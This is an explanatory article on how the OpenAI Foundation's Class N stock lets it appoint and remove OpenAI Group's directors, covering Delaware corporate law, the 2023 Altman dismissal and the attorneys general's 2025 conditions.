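# The OpenAI Foundation's Class N Shares and Its Power to Appoint and Remove OpenAI Group's Directors

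## How a company's directors are chosen, and who controlled OpenAI before 2025

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Since 28 October 2025, OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI Group) has run its business. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit along with the interests of stockholders. The original nonprofit still exists as the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), which received about 26% of OpenAI Group's ordinary equity in the October 2025 change. In an ordinary company, the owners of the other 74% could outvote it, but the Foundation also holds a special class of shares, the Class N stock, through which it appoints OpenAI Group's whole board.

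Delaware, where OpenAI Group is incorporated, allows a company to separate voting rights from financial rights. Several rules in the state's General Corporation Law make this possible.

### Boards, certificates and share classes

Founders create a Delaware corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. Under sections 101 and 102, in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, the certificate must state how many shares of each class the company may issue and what rights each class carries. The founders may add almost any other rule about how the company runs, as long as it does not conflict with Delaware law. The certificate ranks above the bylaws, which are the company's everyday internal rules.

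Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the corporation or supervises the people who do, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. In larger companies the board supervises, which typically means picking the chief executive, approving the largest decisions and stepping in when something goes wrong. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that stockholders must consent to some major transactions, but that business decisions generally belong to the board. It also describes the duties of loyalty and care that directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. A director is therefore not the agent of whoever elected them, and the people who elect directors cannot simply reverse a board decision they dislike.

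Those who elect directors can also replace them. Under the default rule in section 141(k), holders of a majority of the shares with a vote in director elections may remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause, so they need not show misconduct or give a reason. The rule has exceptions for boards whose members serve staggered terms and for companies with cumulative voting, a system that helps minority holders win seats.

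Under these rules, the other shareholders could outvote a 26% holder if every share carried the same vote. But section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, allows a company to issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, as set out in its certificate of incorporation. Technology founders are the best-known users of this arrangement. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives the examples of Facebook and Google, whose founders received shares with ten votes each while the public bought shares with one vote or none.

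Suppose a company called Millbrook Ferries has 100 Class A shares, each with an equal claim on profits. A local charity owns 26 of them and investors own 74. If Class A elected the five directors, the investors could elect all five and later remove them. But suppose the certificate also creates a single Class Z share, which earns no dividends but elects all five directors, and gives it to the charity. Section 141(d) allows this because it permits the certificate to grant any class the right to elect one or more directors. Under the last sentence of section 141(k), when a class elects directors, only that class votes on removing them without cause. The charity still receives 26% of the profits, but it now chooses the whole board, and would continue to do so even if the company sold another thousand Class A shares to somebody else.

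The class rule in section 141(k) covers removal without cause, but the section has no equivalent rule for removal for cause. A certificate creating such a share therefore needs to specify whether other stockholders may ever remove the class's directors.

Real companies have had share structures nearly as extreme as Millbrook's. One was Giant Food, the company in the Delaware Supreme Court case *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). Two families controlled it equally, and each family's class of stock elected two of the four directors. To prevent deadlock, they amended the certificate of incorporation in 1949 to create a third class with one share. The share cost $10, paid no dividends, and entitled its holder to only $10 if the company dissolved, but it elected a fifth director. The company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, received the share and voted himself onto the board. In 1964 the directors made him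 president by three votes to two, and Jacob Lehrman, who held all of one family's voting stock, sued.

The court upheld the arrangement. It read section 151(a) as permitting "stock having voting rights only", and it gave no legal weight to the fact that the class had a single share at a nominal price. The strength of such a class depends on its terms, and the terms the families had written let four of the five directors vote to buy the share back for $10.

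### How stockholders can lose a special right

The certificate contains the right to elect directors, so the obvious way to weaken or remove that right is to amend the certificate. Section 242(b)(1), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, generally requires the board to propose the amendment and declare it advisable, and then a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve it. Under section 242(b)(2), if the amendment would change a class's powers, preferences or special rights for the worse, the holders of that class must also vote on it separately, even if the certificate gives them no vote. (Delaware revised section 242 with effect from 1 August 2026 but did not change paragraph (b)(2).) The investors at Millbrook therefore cannot remove the Class Z share's power unless the charity agrees.

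That protection is narrow. Besides adverse changes to the class's rights, only changes to the par value of its shares or to the number of them that the company may issue trigger a class vote, and a certificate can remove the vote on the number. Creating a *new* class is not one of the listed triggers, although section 242(a)(5) expressly allows a company to create one, even one that ranks above the existing stock. Suppose Millbrook's certificate had given Class Z "five directors" instead of "all directors", and an amendment enlarged the board and let a new Class Y elect six more. The charity would lose its majority even though the wording describing Class Z stayed the same. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as an adverse change to Class Z's powers. The court in *Lehrman*, deciding a different question, treated diluted voting power as "the usual consequence when additional voting stock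 is created".

A careful shareholder therefore bargains for more protection than the statute provides. Section 102(b)(4) allows a certificate of incorporation to require a larger vote than the law does, including from a particular class, and under section 242(b)(4) repealing that requirement takes at least the same vote.

The charity's other safeguard is that the board must propose an amendment first, and the charity picks the board. This works only while the directors side with the charity. In *Insituform of North America v. Chandler*, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery in 1987, the directors opposed the holder of the stock that elected most of them. Insituform repaired sewer pipes, and its special class of stock elected two-thirds of the directors while carrying, on the plaintiffs' count, about 14% of the common vote. In 1987 a majority of that class passed to receivers whom an English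 court had appointed in a dispute among its owners. The sitting directors could no longer predict how the class would vote, so they tried to weaken its control. They postponed the annual meeting and issued 51,000 new shares of the special class to their own chairman, which cut the receivers' share of the class from 52% to just under half. They also rewrote the bylaws to give directors from the other class a veto, and finally proposed a merger that would have turned the special stock into ordinary shares.

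The court issued a preliminary injunction against the merger, and the receivers removed four directors by written consent. Chancellor William Allen upheld the removals, ruling that holders of a class of shares may remove without cause the directors that class elects, and that the holders' motives are irrelevant. The class right survived because a judge stopped the merger in time. The board of any company with a special class could, in principle, use the same main tactics as these directors, issuing new shares and pursuing a merger.

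### Control without stock, 2019 to 2024

Before October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit needed none of this machinery, because its control did not rest on shares at all.

The nonprofit had no owners. It was a Delaware nonstock corporation, which means it had no shares, according to the founding papers attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general. The 2016 bylaws treated the serving directors as the organization's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors, so the board controlled its own membership. The board could also dismiss any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's contract.

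In 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit. This was at first a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the firm and limited partners supply capital, and later a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC need not have a board or stock. Its owners sign an operating agreement that sets out who manages it. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which governed the for-profit. Investors and employees held their interests through a holding company, which was the majority owner of the operating business, while Microsoft was the operating business's minority owner, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025).

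Rights to OpenAI's profits were separate from control of the company. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to one hundred times their investment, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Press reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's share of the equity at about 2%, but the size of that share did not affect who ran the company. Holders of the economic interests had little say. The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a company whose members included OpenAI employees, opens with a notice that the duty to OpenAI's mission comes before "any obligation to generate a profit". Members could not sell their interests or withdraw without the company's consent.

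OpenAI presented this arrangement as a safeguard. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed the later restructuring, is advocacy, but its evidence on this point is OpenAI's own statements. The 2019 announcement described the new company as controlled by the nonprofit's board, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit "fully controlled" the for-profit subsidiary. Altman added that each director had to act to further the mission of safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce that duty.

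"Control" in those years meant running the business. In a later update to the letter, Not for Private Gain called it "management-level" control. OpenAI had a single governing board, at the top, which could hire or dismiss the chief executive, halt a project, or decide that OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's license to its technology would stop. The power to choose directors is less direct, because its holder picks the people who then make the decisions under duties of their own. The distinction is easy to miss because OpenAI uses "control" for both. On its *Our structure* page, the company writes that the nonprofit "always" controlled the for-profit and that the Foundation "continues to control" OpenAI Group.

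### The dismissal of November 2023

The nonprofit's board used its power on Friday 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, who was also one of its six directors. It said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Greg Brockman, the chairman, was not at the meeting. He lost the chair the same day and resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, heard the news a minute before the public did.

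OpenAI's investors could not stop the board from firing Altman. They had no board seats and no vote to remove the directors, as Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Stockholders of a conventional company who objected this strongly could have replaced the board, but OpenAI's directors were responsible for pursuing a mission and were legally accountable to the attorneys general.

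The decision lasted five days. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and nearly the whole staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. (Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures out of 700 employees; Confino has more than 700 out of roughly 750.) By 22 November Altman was chief executive again, though at first without a board seat. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The others left by agreement, because no investor had the legal power to remove them.

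Scholars differ somewhat on why the board lost. Fan and Nguyen stress its own weaknesses, including the lack of any strong way to check a dominant chief executive. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts more weight on "superstakeholders", people and firms who are not conventional stockholders but have a large stake in future profits. On that account, OpenAI had shielded its board from investors' votes but left it exposed to pressure from employees with equity and a supplier with money at risk. The employees wrote in their letter that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, so equity may not explain everything. Either way, the pressure came from outside the legal structure. The staff could resign, and Microsoft could hire them. As Confino pointed out, Microsoft could also withhold the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on.

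## December 2024 to October 2025: how special shares entered the plan

After Altman's return in November 2023, the nonprofit's board kept legal control of OpenAI. Investors balked at this, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. During 2024 the board looked for a structure that would attract more money.

### The first plan: a charity with ordinary shares

On 27 December 2024, in a post titled *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its for-profit arm into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing for-profit for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI said investors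 wanted to back it but, at this scale of investment, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the nonprofit would receive or what voting rights they would carry. Miles Brundage, its former head of AI policy, almost immediately listed the distribution of voting rights among the plan's unanswered questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). If the shares were as ordinary as OpenAI's post suggested, the nonprofit would have the voting power of any other minority shareholder. Press reports in January 2025 valued its stake at about $30 billion, which critics later estimated to be between 9% and 19% of the company.

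### Musk's bid and the special voting rights

On 10 February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who ran the rival company xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman refused (Clark and Metz, *Altman says 'no thank you' to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*, 2025). Four days later the board unanimously rejected the offer. Musk was already suing to stop the restructuring, and his lawyers told the court he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted its conversion (Ghaffary and Metz, *'OpenAI is not for sale'*, 2025).

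Musk's bid could not succeed without the board's agreement. In a hostile takeover, FindLaw explains, a bidder whom the directors have refused may offer to buy shares directly from the stockholders and, with a majority of the votes, replace the board. OpenAI's nonprofit had no stock, so Musk could not do this. Only the directors could sell, and they did not have to accept the best price. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, pointed out that their responsibility was to OpenAI's mission, which made a bid easier to refuse.

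The December plan would have weakened this defense. Investors would have owned most of the new company's stock, and anyone who bought enough of it could, in principle, have chosen the directors.

The following week the Financial Times reported that Altman and the board were considering giving the nonprofit board special voting rights to preserve its power after the conversion. According to TechCentral's summary, the newspaper cited people with direct knowledge of the discussions and said OpenAI had made no firm decision. OpenAI had not announced any such plan.

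Millbrook Ferries, the invented company from the previous section, shows how such rights let their holder block a takeover at any price. Suppose a bidder buys all 74 of the investors' Class A shares. The bidder receives 74% of the profits but cannot elect any directors, because the charity's Class Z share elects all five. Paying twice as much for the Class A shares would not give the bidder any more power. To control the board, the bidder must persuade the charity to sell its special share or give up its rights. A charity whose directors must put a mission first can turn down a very high offer.

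The best-known example is Mark Zuckerberg. He owns less than 15% of Meta, but the other shareholders cannot oust him, as Nusca (2025) noted in *How OpenAI will fend off Elon Musk*. OpenAI was also reportedly considering a "poison pill", which briefly lets existing shareholders buy discounted shares when a hostile bidder appears. That makes a takeover more expensive, but a board can later drop the pill and accept the offer. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, chaired Twitter's board when it tried this defense against Musk, who bought Twitter anyway.

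Special voting rights would work just as well against OpenAI's existing investors, including Microsoft. Nolan suggested that they could also answer criticism that OpenAI was abandoning its mission. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, criticized the restructuring as the board selling OpenAI's assets "to themselves at a fraction of what Musk has offered".

### The reversal of 5 May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI withdrew the part of the plan that ended the nonprofit's control. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit "will control and also be a large shareholder of the PBC". Taylor wrote that the board made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, under which the for-profit would become a PBC and ordinary stock would replace the capped-profit interests.

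The post did not explain how a shareholder without a stated majority would control the company. Taylor partly explained this on a call with reporters, saying that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors and that at first they would probably be the same people who sat on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) reports that he declined to disclose the size of the nonprofit's stake. *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* (PYMNTS) reports that he also called the revised plan "extremely close" to the existing structure.

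Outside observers saw that the nonprofit would probably need special voting rights to keep control. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash. Now What?* (2025) that without a majority of the equity, the nonprofit would need "outsize voting rights" on OpenAI's plans for developing AI. She also asked who would choose the members of each board and how OpenAI would replace the first ones. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, asked whether the nonprofit had supervoting shares or whether new investors could dilute its control. Altman had just told reporters that OpenAI's long-term goal would cost trillions of dollars, and investors who supplied that money would presumably want equity. According to a Refinitiv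 commentary (2025), a super-voting stake for the nonprofit could leave Microsoft and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, owning large parts of the business with little influence over it.

According to ProMarket, SoftBank could halve its planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI failed to finish restructuring by the end of the year. But SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed", Obsolete reported. Microsoft had not yet agreed, and Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) described it as the most important party whose approval OpenAI still needed.

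### What "control" would mean

A week after the announcement, on 12 May, Not For Private Gain (2025) sent the two attorneys general an update to its open letter. The group complained that OpenAI had promised "control" without defining it. OpenAI had not claimed that the nonprofit would own most of the shares, so the group assumed that the nonprofit would get voting control in some other way, perhaps through the special rights that the Financial Times had reported. The group also considered it unsettled whether the nonprofit could fire the new company's directors or executives, citing Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's For-Profit Overhaul Is Far From Being a Done Deal* (2025).

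The gap was serious because a shareholder that can appoint directors but not remove them may have to wait for their terms to end. Not For Private Gain thought that even the power to remove directors would not be enough. By default, a PBC's directors must weigh profit as well as the mission, whoever elected them. If the nonprofit removed directors for putting profit first, their replacements might conclude that the same duty required the same decision. The group therefore asked that the certificate of incorporation place the mission above all other interests and that the nonprofit's powers be "durable and protected from amendment or dilution".

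Three days later, OpenAI gave its fullest account of the nonprofit's control in a letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), answered a different group of critics, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had petitioned Bonta in April. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors", could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and would have consent rights over significant decisions, including a sale of the company. The public learned of these terms when Obsolete obtained the letter and pointed out that it resolved the question about firing directors.

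The lawyers wrote that "details remain to be determined". They did not mention a special class of stock or any other legal device that would carry the powers, and they described the nonprofit's future equity only as "substantial". They applied the word "sole" to appointing directors but not to removing them, so other stockholders might also have the power to remove directors. They did not say whether the consent rights would cover new classes of shares. They also confirmed Not For Private Gain's point about the directors' balancing duty.

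The petitioners had cited Musk's bid and wanted Bonta to obtain a proper valuation of the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the bid was a pretext and that, even if genuine, it would be irrelevant to a restructuring in which control did not change hands.

The letter did not satisfy the critics. Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain letters, told Obsolete that he was glad about the power to hire and fire but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit had over the existing LLC. His co-author Page Hedley questioned whether OpenAI had conceded anything. In a podcast published on 22 May by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025), *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*, Hedley's "cynical, best guess" was that OpenAI had already been considering special voting rights as a takeover defense and was now "repackaging"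 them as a major change. Hedley still thought the nonprofit would probably be unable to fire directors, although the letter to Bonta promised that it could. Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, replied that the default rules mattered little because private companies write so many of their own.

The timing fits Hedley's guess, since the Financial Times report came almost three months before the reversal. But the attorneys general were involved by then. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review on 9 October 2024, and her office later attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Both accounts could be true, because shares that keep out a hostile bidder can also satisfy a regulator who wants the nonprofit to stay in charge.

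### What the attorneys general required

A nonprofit has no stockholders who can sue when its directors give away too much. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Jennings's office identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" because of its mission. Bonta had a similar responsibility in California, where OpenAI had its headquarters and charitable assets. Either attorney general could have gone to court to block the restructuring.

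OpenAI also had little time for a lawsuit. It faced SoftBank's year-end deadline, and its lawyers had told Bonta that the company's recent investments depended on "near-term structure changes". A lawsuit could therefore have cost OpenAI money even if it eventually won. In their letter, the lawyers chose not to argue about the extent of Bonta's authority, citing the "productive cooperation" between OpenAI and the two offices.

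The review lasted more than a year. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and coordinated with Bonta. In September 2025, after several young ChatGPT users had died, the two attorneys general warned OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

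Bonta's office reached a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, when OpenAI completed the change, which it calls the recapitalization. One of her three stated aims was to maintain the nonprofit's control of the PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions she secured, including that the nonprofit would have the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them.

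Under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the nonprofit keeps control and the sole power of appointment "so long as" it holds Class N Common Stock. The promise no longer applies if the nonprofit gives up those shares. OpenAI's public posts of December and May had not mentioned such a class.

The attorneys general also required OpenAI to give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights over the company, and they may hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine it, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). On the day the recapitalization closed, Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes because of its discussions with the two offices.

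Under the December 2024 plan, investors with most of the ordinary shares could have filled every seat on the new company's board. Under the October 2025 terms, only the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can fill them. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the certificate lets stockholders remove some of them too, by a two-thirds vote. Neither plan preserved the nonprofit's earlier right to manage the business directly.

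## October 2025: how the Class N stock appoints and removes directors

Delaware accepted OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation on 28 October 2025. The certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 common and 5,517,192,706 preferred shares, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, an article from a firm that sets up Delaware companies. Preferred stockholders usually have some priority over common stockholders, for instance in getting their money back if the company fails. OpenAI Group's preferred stock comes in several series.

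### The share classes and the odd last share

The authorized number of shares is the most a company may issue without amending its certificate. Most companies leave many of these shares unissued, so the authorized totals do not show what fraction of OpenAI Group anyone owns.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) names two classes of common stock, Class N and Class B. The Foundation holds the Class N stock, which carries the power to appoint and remove directors. The certificate partly exempts Class B stock from the Foundation's veto over new voting shares. OpenAI's structure page says that all equity holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", which grows in value with the company. This describes their financial rights, since the recapitalization ended the old caps on investors' profits. Their voting rights still differ, because only the Class N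 stock can be used to choose the board.

The common stock total is 17.87 billion shares plus one. The extra share is probably a single Class N share, like the one share that elected Giant Food's fifth director. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), written by members of a coalition critical of OpenAI, refers to "a special share of Class N stock". The California agreement's plural, "the Class N shares", leaves some doubt, though lawyers often draft that way whatever the number.

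The Foundation would have the same power with one Class N share or a thousand, as long as it held them all. The number would matter only if the Foundation wanted to give some of that power away, because a single share would be hard to split. If it had several shares, it could transfer some of them to somebody else, as happened at Insituform, where receivers ended up with 52% of the special class.

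The Foundation's ordinary shares are separate from its Class N stock. Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control OpenAI Group's board. Under paragraph 2 of the California agreement, the Foundation's own board decides whether to give up the Class N stock.

### How the Foundation appoints a director

Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation's board of directors the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation's staff and OpenAI Group's investors have no role in these appointments. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the Foundation still had no chief executive in September 2026, but it does not need one to make them.

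The agreement sets no special majority for these decisions. Under the default rule in section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a majority of the board must attend a meeting, and a majority of the directors present decides. A corporation can change those numbers in its certificate or bylaws. The Foundation had 11 directors by October 2026, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. If its bylaws keep the default, six directors could hold a meeting and four of them could appoint or remove a member of OpenAI Group's board. Directors can also act in writing without meeting if they all agree.

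Once its board has voted, the Foundation can use its Class N stock to appoint or remove directors without an election or the approval of other stockholders. In July 2026, David Vélez, who leads the bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who leads the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, which raised OpenAI Group's board from seven directors to nine.

A director may also die or resign mid-term. Under Delaware's default rule in section 223, the remaining directors can fill the empty seat, even when a special class of stock elected the person who left. Applied to OpenAI Group, that rule would let the company's board choose some of its own members. The California agreement gives no procedure for vacancies, but it gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors, with no exception for vacant seats. The natural reading is that the Foundation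 fills every vacancy. The agreement sets no deadline, so the Foundation could also leave a seat empty for a while.

Paragraph 15 limits the Foundation's choice of directors by requiring a majority to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. On a nine-seat board, at least five directors must qualify. OpenAI Group's board decides who does, so it could reject the Foundation's view that a candidate is independent, although that candidate could still take a seat if five others qualified. OpenAI Group must also have a nominating and governance committee, but the committee can only make recommendations. In many companies such a committee effectively picks the new directors, because stockholders usually elect the people it proposes.

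### How the Foundation removes a director

The Foundation removes a director in the same way, by a vote of its board. The agreement does not require it to show cause or warn the director first. That fits the promise in the lawyers' letter of May 2025 that the nonprofit could remove directors "at any time, for any reason". The Foundation can remove any number of directors at once, so it could replace the whole board in one day.

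The Foundation would not have to notify California's attorney general before replacing directors. The 21-day notice requirement covers changes of control, changes to the company's mission, amendments that materially reduce the Class N rights, and moves of either headquarters out of California.

The attorneys general could still object afterwards. The Foundation's directors must follow their duties to its mission and to the public when they use the Class N stock. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation appointed directors who undermine the mission, or failed to remove them. The power to remove a director "for any reason" therefore protects the Foundation against a complaint from that director, but the Foundation's board still needs a proper reason for the removal.

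### The stockholders' vote

The other way to remove a director is by a two-thirds vote of stockholders, under Article V, paragraph 3, of the certificate. But stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than one third of the board in any twelve months.

The California agreement gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors and, in the same sentence, "the power and authority" to remove them, without the word "sole". Many readers miss this difference because the two powers usually appear side by side. A later paragraph, on notice to the attorney general, also mentions a "sole right" only for appointments. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news site, keeps the same distinction in its list of conditions, so the difference looks deliberate.

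Longterm Wiki accurately refers to the Foundation's "exclusive board appointment power", but the Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive. The written summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded a week after the recapitalization, says the Foundation has the right to "appoint and fire" directors but leaves out the stockholders' vote. In the interview itself, Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain letters, calls the Foundation's right to fire "non-exclusive", and the host, Rob Wiblin, explains the two-thirds rule. Aguilar and Bracy are careful at first, writing that the Foundation has "almost complete control" over who sits on the board, but later in the same article they overstate this control by calling the company "governed solely by a nonprofit".

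Delaware law did not require OpenAI to give stockholders this vote. Under the default rule for special classes, only the Foundation could have removed directors without cause, so the vote is a concession to the other stockholders.

How hard it is to remove a director by a two-thirds vote depends on whose shares count. Wiblin describes the rule as letting "two-thirds of the general investors" fire a director, which could mean that only the investors' shares count. Investors owned about 74% of the stock at the recapitalization, so holders of about 49% of all the stock would then be enough. Not For Private Gain, which cites the article and paragraph, treats the vote as one of all stockholders and notes that the Foundation's 26% would make it harder for others to remove a director whom the Foundation supports. On that reading, removing a director without the Foundation's support would take about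 nine tenths of the other shares.

Not For Private Gain's reading is better, because a limit that applies only to the "other" stockholders makes sense if the Foundation also votes. Whitmer also helped to write the statement, so Wiblin was probably simplifying the same rule for listeners. Either way, the Foundation uses its Class N stock to appoint directors, but only its ordinary shares help to keep them on the board.

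The Foundation's method also takes less effort. It needs a vote of about a dozen people at most, while investors have to organize a vote among many holders with different interests, which Not For Private Gain calls "much more complicated".

### Nine seats, three removals

OpenAI Group's board has had nine members since July 2026, so one third of it is three. Suppose investors with enough votes remove three directors on 1 March 2027, and the Foundation's board appoints three new people that evening. The company then has nine directors again, all chosen by the Foundation, and the investors cannot remove anyone else until March 2028.

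The investors have removed three directors, but they have not put anyone on the board, and the Foundation can choose replacements with the same views. It may even be able to reappoint the same three people. The California agreement does not ban reappointing a removed director, Not For Private Gain mentions no ban in its account of Article V, and Delaware's removal statute does not disqualify anyone from returning. OpenAI Group's bylaws could contain a ban, since bylaws can set qualifications for directors. Without one, the Foundation could reappoint all three, and the investors' vote would do no more than register their disapproval. But that would openly insult people whose money the company needs, so the Foundation might well prefer to appoint three new people.

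Most of OpenAI Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, and investors cannot remove them from it. If those directors were removed from OpenAI Group's board, they could still help the Foundation choose their replacements.

Still, the investors' vote has some value. Suppose that five of the nine directors oppose a large advertising contract and four support it. If investors remove three of the opponents, the four supporters become a majority of the remaining six, and six of nine directors are enough to hold a meeting under Delaware's default rule. The supporters could then sign the contract the same day. The Foundation can restore the old majority by filling the empty seats, but the contract may already be binding unless the Foundation's board fills them before the company's board next meets.

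The threat of removal could matter more than any vote. Directors who want to keep their seats have a reason not to anger the holders of two thirds of the stock, even though the Foundation appointed them. Not For Private Gain warned that investors might remove directors whom they saw as too focused on the charitable mission. It concluded that any such power weakens the nonprofit's control, although the yearly limit prevents the worst abuse. Without that limit, investors with enough votes could remove each new director immediately until the Foundation appointed one they liked.

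Under the limit, investors who wanted to remove all nine of the original directors would need three votes, in March 2027, March 2028 and March 2029, while the Foundation could remove them all in one. The Foundation could also remove a director who had started to side with the investors, and that removal would not count toward anyone's limit.

The investors' right is best understood as a slow and partial veto over individuals. It can deprive the Foundation of up to three people a year whom it wanted on the board, but it does not let the investors choose a director of their own.

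### What choosing the directors leaves out

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit ran the business directly. The Foundation's power to choose directors does not let it set prices, approve budgets, hire engineers or cancel products. If it dislikes a decision, it can try to persuade the directors or replace them.

New directors would not have to reverse the decision, because they would have the same duty to balance profit and mission, which the Foundation cannot waive by appointing somebody sympathetic. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, an analysis of the lawyers' letter of May 2025, calls the nonprofit's move from active manager to a shareholder that hires and fires directors "much more familiar and investor-friendly".

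The balancing duty does not apply to safety and security issues, on which the certificate requires the company's directors to consider only the mission and ignore the stockholders' financial interests. If the Foundation appoints directors because they care about safety, it can therefore expect the law to support them when they act on that concern. The balancing duty still applies to other decisions. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a subject where commercial interests might conflict with the mission but the special rule does not explicitly apply.

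Lawsuits are unlikely to enforce OpenAI Group's mission. The same 2025 analysis reported that legal scholars could not find a case in which a court had held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission. If the directors neglected the mission in an ordinary business decision, the threat of replacement would be one of the few practical ways to make them change course.

The Foundation also has a more direct power over safety, separate from its power to choose directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop the release of a model. The California agreement requires a separate contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group to give the committee this right of approval. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model release.

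The Foundation has no such direct power over the chief executive, Sam Altman. Only OpenAI Group's board can dismiss him. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, two thirds of the company's nonemployee directors must agree, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), a trade newsletter's report on the same trial. The nonprofit's board had previously needed only a simple majority. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk, made this comparison.

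Schizer calculated that Altman, on a board with seven voting members, could keep the job with the support of two other directors. That figure is consistent with counting Altman's own vote. If only the six nonemployee directors voted, Altman would need the support of three. Altman is the only employee on the present board of nine, so eight directors would vote. Six would have to agree to dismiss Altman, so any three could block the dismissal.

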